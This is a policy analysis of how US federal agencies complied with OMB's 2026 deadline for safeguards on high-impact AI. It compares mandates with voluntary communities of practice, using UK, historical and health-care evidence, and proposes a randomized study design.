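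Some entries also improved. For the translation tool, ICE now named the vendor, the risks and the steps it was taking to reduce them. Tom Bowman, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, called the entry "what a good disclosure looks like". The Transportation Security Administration raised one screening tool, Answer Engine, to high-impact and described its safeguards, though it said an appeals process was not applicable.

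### One waiver, and a wider power to grant them

The only waiver FedScoop described was for a tool at the Energy Department's Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons learned. It exempts the tool from one required practice, independent review. The department classified the tool as not high-impact, and only high-impact tools need waivers, so either the classification was wrong or the waiver was unnecessary.

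Agencies probably issued so few waivers more because relabeling was easier than because they had met the practices and had nothing to waive. The entries from NASA, State and the EPA count against the second explanation.

Another reason is how OMB wrote the rule. Under the earlier memo, an agency that needed more time could ask OMB for an extension. In December 2024, Homeland Security reported no waivers but five short extensions that OMB had approved, according to FedScoop's *Department of Homeland Security reveals nearly 160 ways it’s using AI*. M-25-21 offers only the waiver, and an agency that just needed two more months to finish an assessment met neither of the waiver's two grounds. To comply, it had to switch the system off, but it was easier to write "in progress" and keep using it.

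OMB also requires an agency with no active waivers to say so publicly. Most agencies did not mention waivers in their inventory entries, although some may have posted a notice elsewhere on their websites.

Homeland Security has since given its chief AI officer much more discretion. A directive that took effect in September 2026 lets the officer waive any requirement in it, including its bans on certain uses, according to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026). One ban covers improper large-scale monitoring or tracking of individuals. The same month, ICE awarded a $125 million contract for services that could monitor a million people. ICE said it would check any use of AI under the contract against the directive.

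Bowman said that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule," objecting that the officer can lift a ban without independent review, notice to the public or Congress, or an expiration date. The directive requires waivers to be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so the officer should still have to follow OMB's procedure to waive one of the seven practices. The wider waiver power matters most for rules that Homeland Security had added itself, such as the ban on mass monitoring, because OMB's reporting duties don't clearly apply to them.

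### Shutdowns, staff cuts and follow-up

Agencies lost time to two shutdowns. The first, in the autumn of 2025, lasted 43 days, about an eighth of the year that agencies had to comply. OMB delayed the 2025 inventories because of it but kept the April 3 deadline. The second, a partial shutdown, had limited Homeland Security's work for more than 50 days when FedScoop ran its survey. Together they covered about a quarter of the year that department had to comply.

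Darrell West, a senior fellow at Brookings, told FedScoop that the shutdown was no excuse because people knew the deadline was coming. Homeland Security's actions support that conclusion better than his argument does. ICE added 25 AI uses between July 2025 and January 2026, a period that includes the whole first shutdown. It started using the résumé tool that January, before pre-deployment testing was finished. The people who assess systems are often not the people who buy them, so one office may have been overwhelmed while another was launching tools, but that would still be a choice about where to put staff.

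Staff cuts are a more serious explanation. The National Institutes of Health, part of HHS, lost more than 4,000 people in about a year and had roughly 17,000 left in early 2026, while its AI uses rose from 82 to 124, according to Federal News Network's *NIH expands AI pilots amid staffing reductions* (2026).

The best-known complaint about cuts is weaker evidence than it appears. The Agriculture Department's Rudolf Rojas called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" in October 2026, six months after the deadline, and he was discussing agents in general, not high-impact systems. Will reported that he also set conditions, saying that agents should have minimal privileges and that the agency should have a strong risk framework and monitor its networks continuously. At the same event, Ajay Phogat, an adviser at CBP, favored keeping people in the loop.

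A shortage of staff also does not fit the pattern of which agencies were late. VA answered nine questions about each of 90 systems, while HHS, which had only two high-impact uses in its inventory, posted no update.

All the agencies also had more than a year to prepare, because OMB first required similar practices in March 2024. Anex-Ries called this "a pretty decent runway even for government agencies". From January to April 2025 it was unclear which of the old rules would survive, but both the 2024 memo and M-25-21 required testing, impact assessments and monitoring. ICE began using Mobile Fortify in May 2025, a month after M-25-21 came out, so it adopted the app knowing the rules and the deadline.

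The shutdowns and cuts probably account for some weeks or months of delay, but weak follow-up explains why agencies could miss the deadline with high-impact systems still operating. OMB does not appear to have publicly named a late agency or ordered one to turn a system off. It may have pressed agencies in private, which could be why Homeland Security posted in July, though months of press attention could also be the reason. OMB has published no overall count of the systems that passed, stopped or simply continued, because its government-wide file ends 11 days after the deadline.

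By early December 2026 OMB apparently had not issued instructions for the 2026 inventory either. That inventory will be the first that agencies complete after the April deadline. If OMB keeps the nine questions, an agency that answers "in progress" for a deployed high-impact system will be reporting its own violation, unless it also reports a waiver.

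## Voluntary and required practices compared

By April 2026, OMB had for two years required agencies to put safeguards on their riskiest AI, and GSA's AI Community of Practice had members in more than 100 agencies. Staff who tested their systems well could have learned to do so from either the mandates or the community. Separating the effects of the two requires finding agencies, practices or periods that had one without the other. The federal government has a few such cases, all of them flawed. Other useful comparisons come from American cities before the Second World War, the UK government and health care.

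### Comparisons inside the federal government

OMB requires some practices by a set date and only recommends others. A statute requires the inventory of AI uses, and 56 agencies appear in the 2025 inventory. Recording lessons from AI purchases was only recommended. Officials at the four agencies GAO audited said they weren't prepared to share lessons because no agency policy required them to collect any.

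Documentation is a less clear case. In 2023 the community's working groups published model cards, short documents that usually describe a model's purpose and performance. The 2024 inventory included a question on whether such documentation was available. Das and colleagues found that 17.2% of entries were listed as having complete documentation, 31.9% limited documentation and 16.3% none. There is no earlier figure for comparison, so it is unclear whether the cards increased documentation.

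These cases suggest that orders work better than recommendations, but OMB did not choose its requirements at random. It probably requires practices it can check and leaves harder ones as advice, so the recommended practices might have spread slowly even under an order. Governance bodies also spread without an order. Thirteen smaller agencies reported having one in 2024, although OMB required them only of the 24 largest. An agency can set up a board, or rename an old one, far more easily than it can test a system.

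A better test would be whether agencies continue a practice after OMB stops requiring it. In April 2025 OMB stopped requiring agencies to notify people when AI contributed to a decision against them and to test for unequal performance across demographic groups. If agencies still do both, habit or professional norms must be sustaining the practices. But OMB also removed the question about notice from the inventory form, so outsiders can't tell whether agencies still notify people. An auditor could find out by asking agencies for a recent notice from systems whose 2024 entries listed notices.

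For 14 months, from autumn 2019 to December 2020, the community existed and agencies had almost no duties specific to AI. If testing improved in that period, an order is unlikely to be the reason, but nobody measured whether it did. The 2023 inventory file had only ten fields, and OMB first asked about safeguards in 2024, when its memo already required them. The network was also young and small, so a finding of no effect would be weak evidence about the larger network that followed. Auditors could still recover some of this history, because the IRS had 43 AI uses that began before August 2022 and any test reports for them should be dated.

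**January to April 2025.** President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, but M-24-10 stayed in force until OMB replaced it on April 3. Agencies knew only that OMB would revise the memo. These ten weeks therefore don't show what agencies do when a mandate disappears.

There seems to be no public record of agencies withdrawing their AI policies in those weeks. That is weak evidence of commitment, because leaving a directive on a website takes less work than withdrawing it. The IRS did suspend its quality reviews of inventory entries in early 2025, though staff cuts are a more likely cause than the revocation. The later inventory is also inconclusive. Agencies kept the top risk label on 228 of the 272 uses that Das and colleagues could follow, but M-25-21 was in force by then. Test records for systems that agencies launched during the gap would be more informative.

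### How a voluntary framework became a rule

A voluntary document can also change practice by supplying the content of a later order. NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, after collecting comments on its drafts from more than 240 organizations. Nine months later, Executive Order 14110 directed OMB to require practices derived from that framework and from another voluntary document, the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. The order listed six such practices, and OMB included versions of them in M-24-10.

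M-25-21 kept four of the six in some form, including monitoring and human review, but dropped notice and the separate test for discrimination. So people who write voluntary guidance can shape rules, but a president decides which parts become binding and for how long. The community may have had a similar but smaller influence, since its organizers say its survey of practitioners informed the executive order. But NIST's consultation was much broader than a community of practice, since most of the 240 organizations were not agencies learning from one another.

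This history makes the US comparisons harder to interpret. An agency that monitored its AI systems in 2023 may have been following NIST's voluntary guidance, but in 2025 the same work counted as compliance with OMB's requirements. Crediting the mandate for that work would overlook that the agency had started earlier.

### Civil service reform in American cities

In the late nineteenth century, American cities began to replace political patronage with civil service rules such as competitive examinations. In a classic 1983 study, the sociologists Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker compared required and voluntary adoption of these rules from 1880 to 1935. The rules spread rapidly in states that required cities to adopt them and gradually in states that left the choice to each city. This resembles the difference between order-led and imitation-led adoption in the Bass model.

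Tolbert and Zucker also examined which cities adopted the rules without being ordered to. In the early years, a city's characteristics helped predict adoption, which suggests that those cities were trying to solve their own problems. Later those characteristics stopped predicting adoption, and they concluded that cities were by then adopting the rules because people had come to expect them of a well-run city.

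The study supports the idea that orders spread a practice much faster. But states with strong reform movements were probably more likely to pass a requirement, and cities there might have adopted the rules sooner anyway. Tolbert and Zucker also measured whether a city had adopted the rules, not whether its mayor had stopped giving jobs to friends, so part of a fast rise under a mandate could be adoption on paper. And slow spread among cities acting on their own doesn't show how fast the rules would have spread through an organized network of officials.

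State governments allow a modern version of this comparison, because their staff can join GSA's community but OMB's memos don't bind state agencies. A researcher could compare state agencies that have many members with those that have few. Any differences could also come from states' own AI rules, or from interested agencies being more likely to join.

### The UK's register of algorithms

The UK introduced the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard as a voluntary practice, then made it compulsory with its basic content largely unchanged. Public bodies use the standard's template to describe their algorithmic tools, and the government publishes the completed records online. The standard covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact with the public directly.

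The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard was voluntary when it appeared in November 2021. In February 2024 the UK government announced that central departments would have to use it. The requirement also covers certain arm's-length bodies, which are public organizations that work with some independence from ministers. The rest of the public sector is only encouraged to use the standard, according to the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies*.

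| Date | Published records | Status of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Fewer than 10 | Voluntary |
| March 2024 | 7 | Requirement announced the month before |
| January 2025 | 33 | Phased introduction in central government |
| May 2025 | 59 | The same |
| About April 2026 | 125 | Departments had published records for all the tools they had identified by March 2025 |

The 2022 figure comes from *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026), which compares China and the UK. Computer Weekly gives the count for March 2024. The Committee of Public Accounts, the parliamentary committee that examines public spending, gives the January 2025 count in *Use of AI in Government* (2025). The last two figures come from the Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) and from *Designing transparency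 for government AI*, an article on an OECD website.

Public bodies published about one record every four months before March 2024, almost four a month over the next 14 months, and about six a month after that. Some of the increase must reflect growing use of AI, and the comparison with China suggests there were fewer tools to record in the early years. But bodies were also failing to record some tools. In the National Audit Office survey that Computer Weekly cites, only eight of 32 organizations said they always or usually complied with the standard.

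Eleven months after the announcement there were only 33 records, and the Committee of Public Accounts complained of slow progress. The government did not set out exactly which bodies and tools the requirement covered until December 2024, when it published the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024). According to the Government Digital Service's *Working in the open*, officials held support sessions from July 2025 to help public bodies list their tools and write records. Departments also had an end-of-year target, which they met. The requirement, the clearer scope, the support sessions and the target came close together, so the counts can't show how much each contributed.

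The UK managed this without penalties. Nobody outside the organization checks a record, and a body that fails to publish one can still use the tool. Since February 2025 many Australian agencies have had to publish a statement on their use of AI. *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reports that researchers at ADM+S, an Australian center that studies automated decision-making, found many of the statements hard to find or uninformative. In *Most Australian government agencies aren't transparent about how they use AI*, ADM+S called the requirement "binding in theory but toothless in practice", pointing to the lack of penalties and of a central register. The UK has no penalties either, so its central register and the team that chased departments for records may explain some of the difference, though comparing two countries with different requirements can't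 prove that.

The UK figures are also weak evidence that a rule for some bodies influences others. Of 36 records that the Government Digital Service published in the months before May 2025, ten came from local councils and devolved governments, which the requirement did not cover. The mandate may have made the template familiar and respectable, though ten records is a small number given that the UK has hundreds of councils.

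This evidence does not show that the tools became safer. Two English police forces published a record in 2022 for a tool that grades the risk of further domestic abuse. The record listed 46 risk factors, and in it the forces promised an impact assessment before deployment. By 2025 they had not updated the record, and outsiders knew only from other sources that the tool was on hold. Officials evaluated the records in March 2026 for public understanding and trust, but did not look at how well departments tested their tools.

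Parliament also found that in March 2025 the UK government had no systematic way to collect and spread lessons from AI pilots. The government was getting more of the records it had required, but lessons, which it had not required, went largely uncollected, as in the US.

### What health-care studies measured

Researchers have studied communities of practice more thoroughly in health care than in government, but for years they learned little about whether the communities worked. Li, Grimshaw and colleagues (2009), in *Use of communities of practice in business and health care sectors*, searched the literature from 1991 to 2005 and examined 13 primary studies from health care. None met their criteria for a quantitative analysis, so they concluded that effectiveness "remained unclear". Researchers had also used the term for everything from journal clubs to projects spanning several sites, so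 it is hard to judge communities of practice as a whole.

*How and why are communities of practice established in the healthcare sector?* (Ranmuthugala, Plumb and colleagues, 2011) reviewed 31 primary studies for demonstrated rather than self-reported changes in practice. Twenty-four of the studies were qualitative. In one of these, clinicians said they had applied 55% of what they learned at journal clubs and case conferences, but the researchers did not verify this. In a trial on the quality of doctors' referral letters, only five of the 15 recruits finished.

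Several of the quantitative studies could not separate the effect of a community of practice from the effects of other measures. In one project, ten hospitals cut bloodstream infections from 1.7 to 0.4 per 1,000 days of catheter use. They had a community of practice, but they also had project teams, evidence-based procedures and the direct involvement of hospital leaders. It would be similarly hard to tell which measure helped if a federal agency improved under an OMB memo, a new chief AI officer and a GSA course.

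Better evidence came from a federal agency, the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). *The aims and effectiveness of communities of practice in healthcare* (Noar, Jeffery and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 50 studies, only one of which was a randomized trial. The trial tested ways of recruiting 122 VA hospitals to a voluntary program for heart patients going home. Some hospitals received only the usual national announcements. An existing network of heart-failure staff encouraged the others to join, using email and teleconferences every two months. In the network group, 54% of hospitals enrolled, compared with 10% in the other group.

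The network's work cost an estimated $10,200. If the two groups were about the same size, it recruited about 27 extra hospitals at around $380 each. Few federal initiatives are that cheap. Because hospitals were randomly assigned, the difference is unlikely to come from keener hospitals choosing to join the network.

The researchers did not measure whether the program achieved its purpose of reducing hospital readmissions. Enrolling is closer to adopting a policy than to changing care, though the network's hospitals also had more related projects planned or under way. Because enrollment was voluntary, the trial compares a network with an announcement and does not test a requirement to enroll.

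The heart-failure network also differed from GSA's community. *How successful was the use of a community of practice* (Sahay, Mittman and colleagues, 2022) reports that the network had 1,341 members over nine years, all interested in one disease and working in one health system. The network met online every two months and in person once a year. GSA's community reported about nine times as many members, from many professions and agencies, and most had probably signed up for a class.

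Sahay and colleagues, including Paul Heidenreich, who led the randomized trial, concluded that such networks have strong effects on the quality of care, including for required initiatives. Their survey is weak evidence for this, because only 24.9% of the 878 members surveyed replied, and satisfied members are more likely to reply. They also counted as "active" anyone who had attended a single meeting, asked for slides or completed a survey.

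### Do orders and networks help each other?

A common view is that an order gives staff a reason to act, while a network teaches them how. Testing this properly requires comparing four groups of staff, those with only an order, only a network, both, or neither. Nobody has studied all four together, but two health-care trials each cover a different two.

| | Ordinary announcements or support | Network |
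|---|---|---|
| **No order** | 10% of VA hospitals enrolled | 54% of VA hospitals enrolled |
| **Order** | Mental health staff learned a required tool with the usual support | Staff knew the required tool better and used it more |

The bottom row comes from the only randomized controlled trial that Ranmuthugala and colleagues found. *Exploring the evidence base for Communities of Practice in health research* identifies it as a Canadian study by Barwick, Peters and Boydell. Researchers randomly assigned staff who worked with children at six mental health organizations to a community of practice or to the usual support. The organizations had just begun to require a standard questionnaire for measuring patients' progress. After a year, the community's members knew more about the questionnaire and used it more, but they did not report a significantly greater change in their overall practice.

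This small trial of a well-defined tool is the most direct support for the idea that orders and networks complement each other, because everyone was under the same order and only some had the network. Its researchers cautioned against generalizing. Testing a face-matching system is less standardized than completing a questionnaire, so colleagues' advice could be more valuable, or no colleague may have good advice to give.

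Some of the federal record supports the idea. Practitioners did not yet know how often to monitor risky AI when OMB required them to do it, and they kept asking for guidance. Thousands of people registered for a GSA training series that ended a month before the December 2024 deadline under M-24-10. But thousands had also attended the network's Stanford course in 2023, before there was any list of mandatory safeguards. Interest in AI was rising anyway, and ChatGPT may have created more of the demand for training than OMB did.

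A lack of know-how explains agencies' responses to the April 2026 deadline less well. If that had been the main problem, the agencies with the most systems to assess should have struggled most. Yet VA, which had the most, answered the safeguard questions, while HHS, which had only two, posted no update. Weak follow-up by OMB is a better explanation, and a community of practice can't fix that.

Mandates can also help communities of practice. A requirement to write lessons down would give members material to discuss, and they could warn one another about entries that make a product sound better than it is.

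### Do shared templates spread the minimum?

Sharing documents could also do harm. If a department circulates a form that barely meets OMB's requirements, others might copy it and do no more. The network would then spread minimal compliance instead of good testing.

Agencies' inventories disclosed less about demographic variables in 2025 than in 2024, even though agencies left fewer answers blank. Among entries that had to describe the demographic variables an AI system used, Das and colleagues found that blanks fell from 57.6% to 34.5%. The number of entries that named any variables also fell, from 65 to 36, and many answers gave only a general assurance.

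A similar problem appeared in Australia. According to Region's (2026) summary, the report from the ADM+S researchers recommends revising the standard so that agencies can't meet it only "formally".

There is less evidence that networks are responsible. If staff were passing a stock excuse between agencies, the same sentence should appear in several departments' inventories. But most of the repetition in the 2025 justifications came from one department, Justice, whose stock sentence paraphrases OMB's definition, so the order is its most likely source. Much of the wording shared by agencies' 2024 compliance plans also came from OMB, through its template.

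This check covers only one kind of text, and agencies could pass on a lax attitude without the wording. An office that has never tested anything may do better copying a colleague's mediocre form than starting from scratch. Copying is riskier for offices that would have done more on their own. A form with fields for the number of cases tested and the error rate is harder to fill with assurances, whether it comes from OMB or a colleague.

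### The bad system nobody bought

Defenders of networks can object that most of this evidence is about systems that agencies have bought or built. A network can also prevent a purchase, for example if an analyst warns a friend in another agency that a face-matching product performs badly on dark photographs, and the friend's agency doesn't buy it. Preventing such purchases may be the most valuable thing a network does, but it produces no inventory entry, test report or waiver, so an evaluator who counts those documents will miss it.

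The objection is right that a lack of recorded successes is not evidence that the network failed, but it is not evidence of success either. Orders also have effects that go unrecorded. An office may drop a plan to avoid writing the impact assessment that M-25-21 requires, and that leaves no entry. Counting unseen successes therefore doesn't favor either channel.

Evaluators can also find decisions not to buy, because agencies research the market, draft requirements and sometimes cancel requests for bids, and staff remember why they didn't buy. GAO's auditors were asking about purchases when they learned about the licensing proposal that the Army rejected. An evaluator could ask contracting officers which AI products they rejected in the past year, what changed their minds and who told them about it.

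If networks prevent many bad purchases, offices with active members should also have lower failure rates among the products they buy. Suppose two offices each consider 20 products, five of them bad. The first is warned about all five and buys the other 15, none of which fails. The second gets no warnings, buys all 20, and a quarter of them fail. This comparison works only if somebody tests the products in both offices, because an office that never looks for failures will seem to have none.

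### A study that could settle it

The strongest feasible study design would be a stepped-wedge trial, in which offices join a structured peer program in random order. The program would be more demanding than GSA's monthly meetings. Small groups of staff from different agencies might meet every two weeks for six months, each bringing a real system to test, and review one another's results. A quarter of the offices could start immediately and another quarter every six months, so all would have started by month 18.

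Random order deals with the main weakness of the federal comparisons, which is that careful offices tend to volunteer first. Phased entry deals with the other, because at each stage offices inside and outside the program are living under the same OMB rules. The analysis could use the equation

Y = a + b + θX

Y is the share of an office's systems that pass an audit on a given date. The term a stands for the office's habits, which don't change during the study, and b stands for whatever affects every office on that date, such as a new memo. X is 1 if the office has joined the program and 0 if it hasn't, so θ is the effect of the program.

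The study must measure its outcome by auditing real systems. Auditors would choose systems at random from a list fixed before the study began, so that offices couldn't avoid an audit by relabeling a system. A system would pass if staff could produce a dated test on realistic data, with error rates, and show that the official who approved the system had considered the result. Auditors would not know which offices had joined a community of practice. They would also record systems that an office had delayed, restricted or rejected, and ask why.

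The federal government may barely have enough systems for this study. Suppose auditors examine five systems in each of 40 offices when half the offices have joined, and suppose 40% of systems pass without the program and 60% with it. If the systems were independent, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.4 × 0.6/100 + 0.6 × 0.4/100), or about 7 percentage points. But systems in the same office share staff and working practices. With a correlation of 0.2, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.8, and the standard error rises to about 9 points. The study would then detect the 20-point effect only slightly more than half the time.

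Raising the study's statistical power to the conventional 80% would take about 70 offices and 340 audits, but the 2025 inventory listed only 227 deployed high-impact uses. The study could add the 110 uses that agencies had presumed high-impact and then relabeled, which would also show whether those systems are as harmless as the agencies believe. Auditing each office before and after it joins would reduce the number needed. VA, Justice and Homeland Security reported 384 of the government's 445 high-impact uses, so most of the offices would have to come from those three departments.

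VA has run trials like this on its own hospitals. *A Stepped Wedge Cluster Randomized Trial of the STRIDE Supervised Walking Program* (Hastings, Stechuchak and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial in which eight hospitals received random start dates for a program that helps patients walk, and half also received extra help running it. *Costs and implementation outcomes associated with strategies to increase use* describes a later trial that randomly assigned 35 VA medical centers to two levels of support. Of the 16 centers eligible for the higher level, 13 missed an early target and were offered more intensive help. Random assignment therefore appears to be acceptable inside a federal department, at least for walking programs.

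Members might still pass on what they learned to offices that had not yet joined, which would make the program look less effective than it is. Having offices that work closely together join at the same time would limit this. The existing community would stay open to everyone, so the result would show what a more structured program adds to it.

Because every office would be under M-25-21 from the start, the design so far tests only the network. It could also test demand if auditors gave a random half of the offices a year's notice of an audit and gave the rest none. If the program improved testing only in offices that expected an audit, orders and networks would work only together. An equal improvement in both halves would mean that peers can teach good testing without much pressure from above. If the warning improved testing and the program did not, GSA's staff time would be better spent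 on checking.
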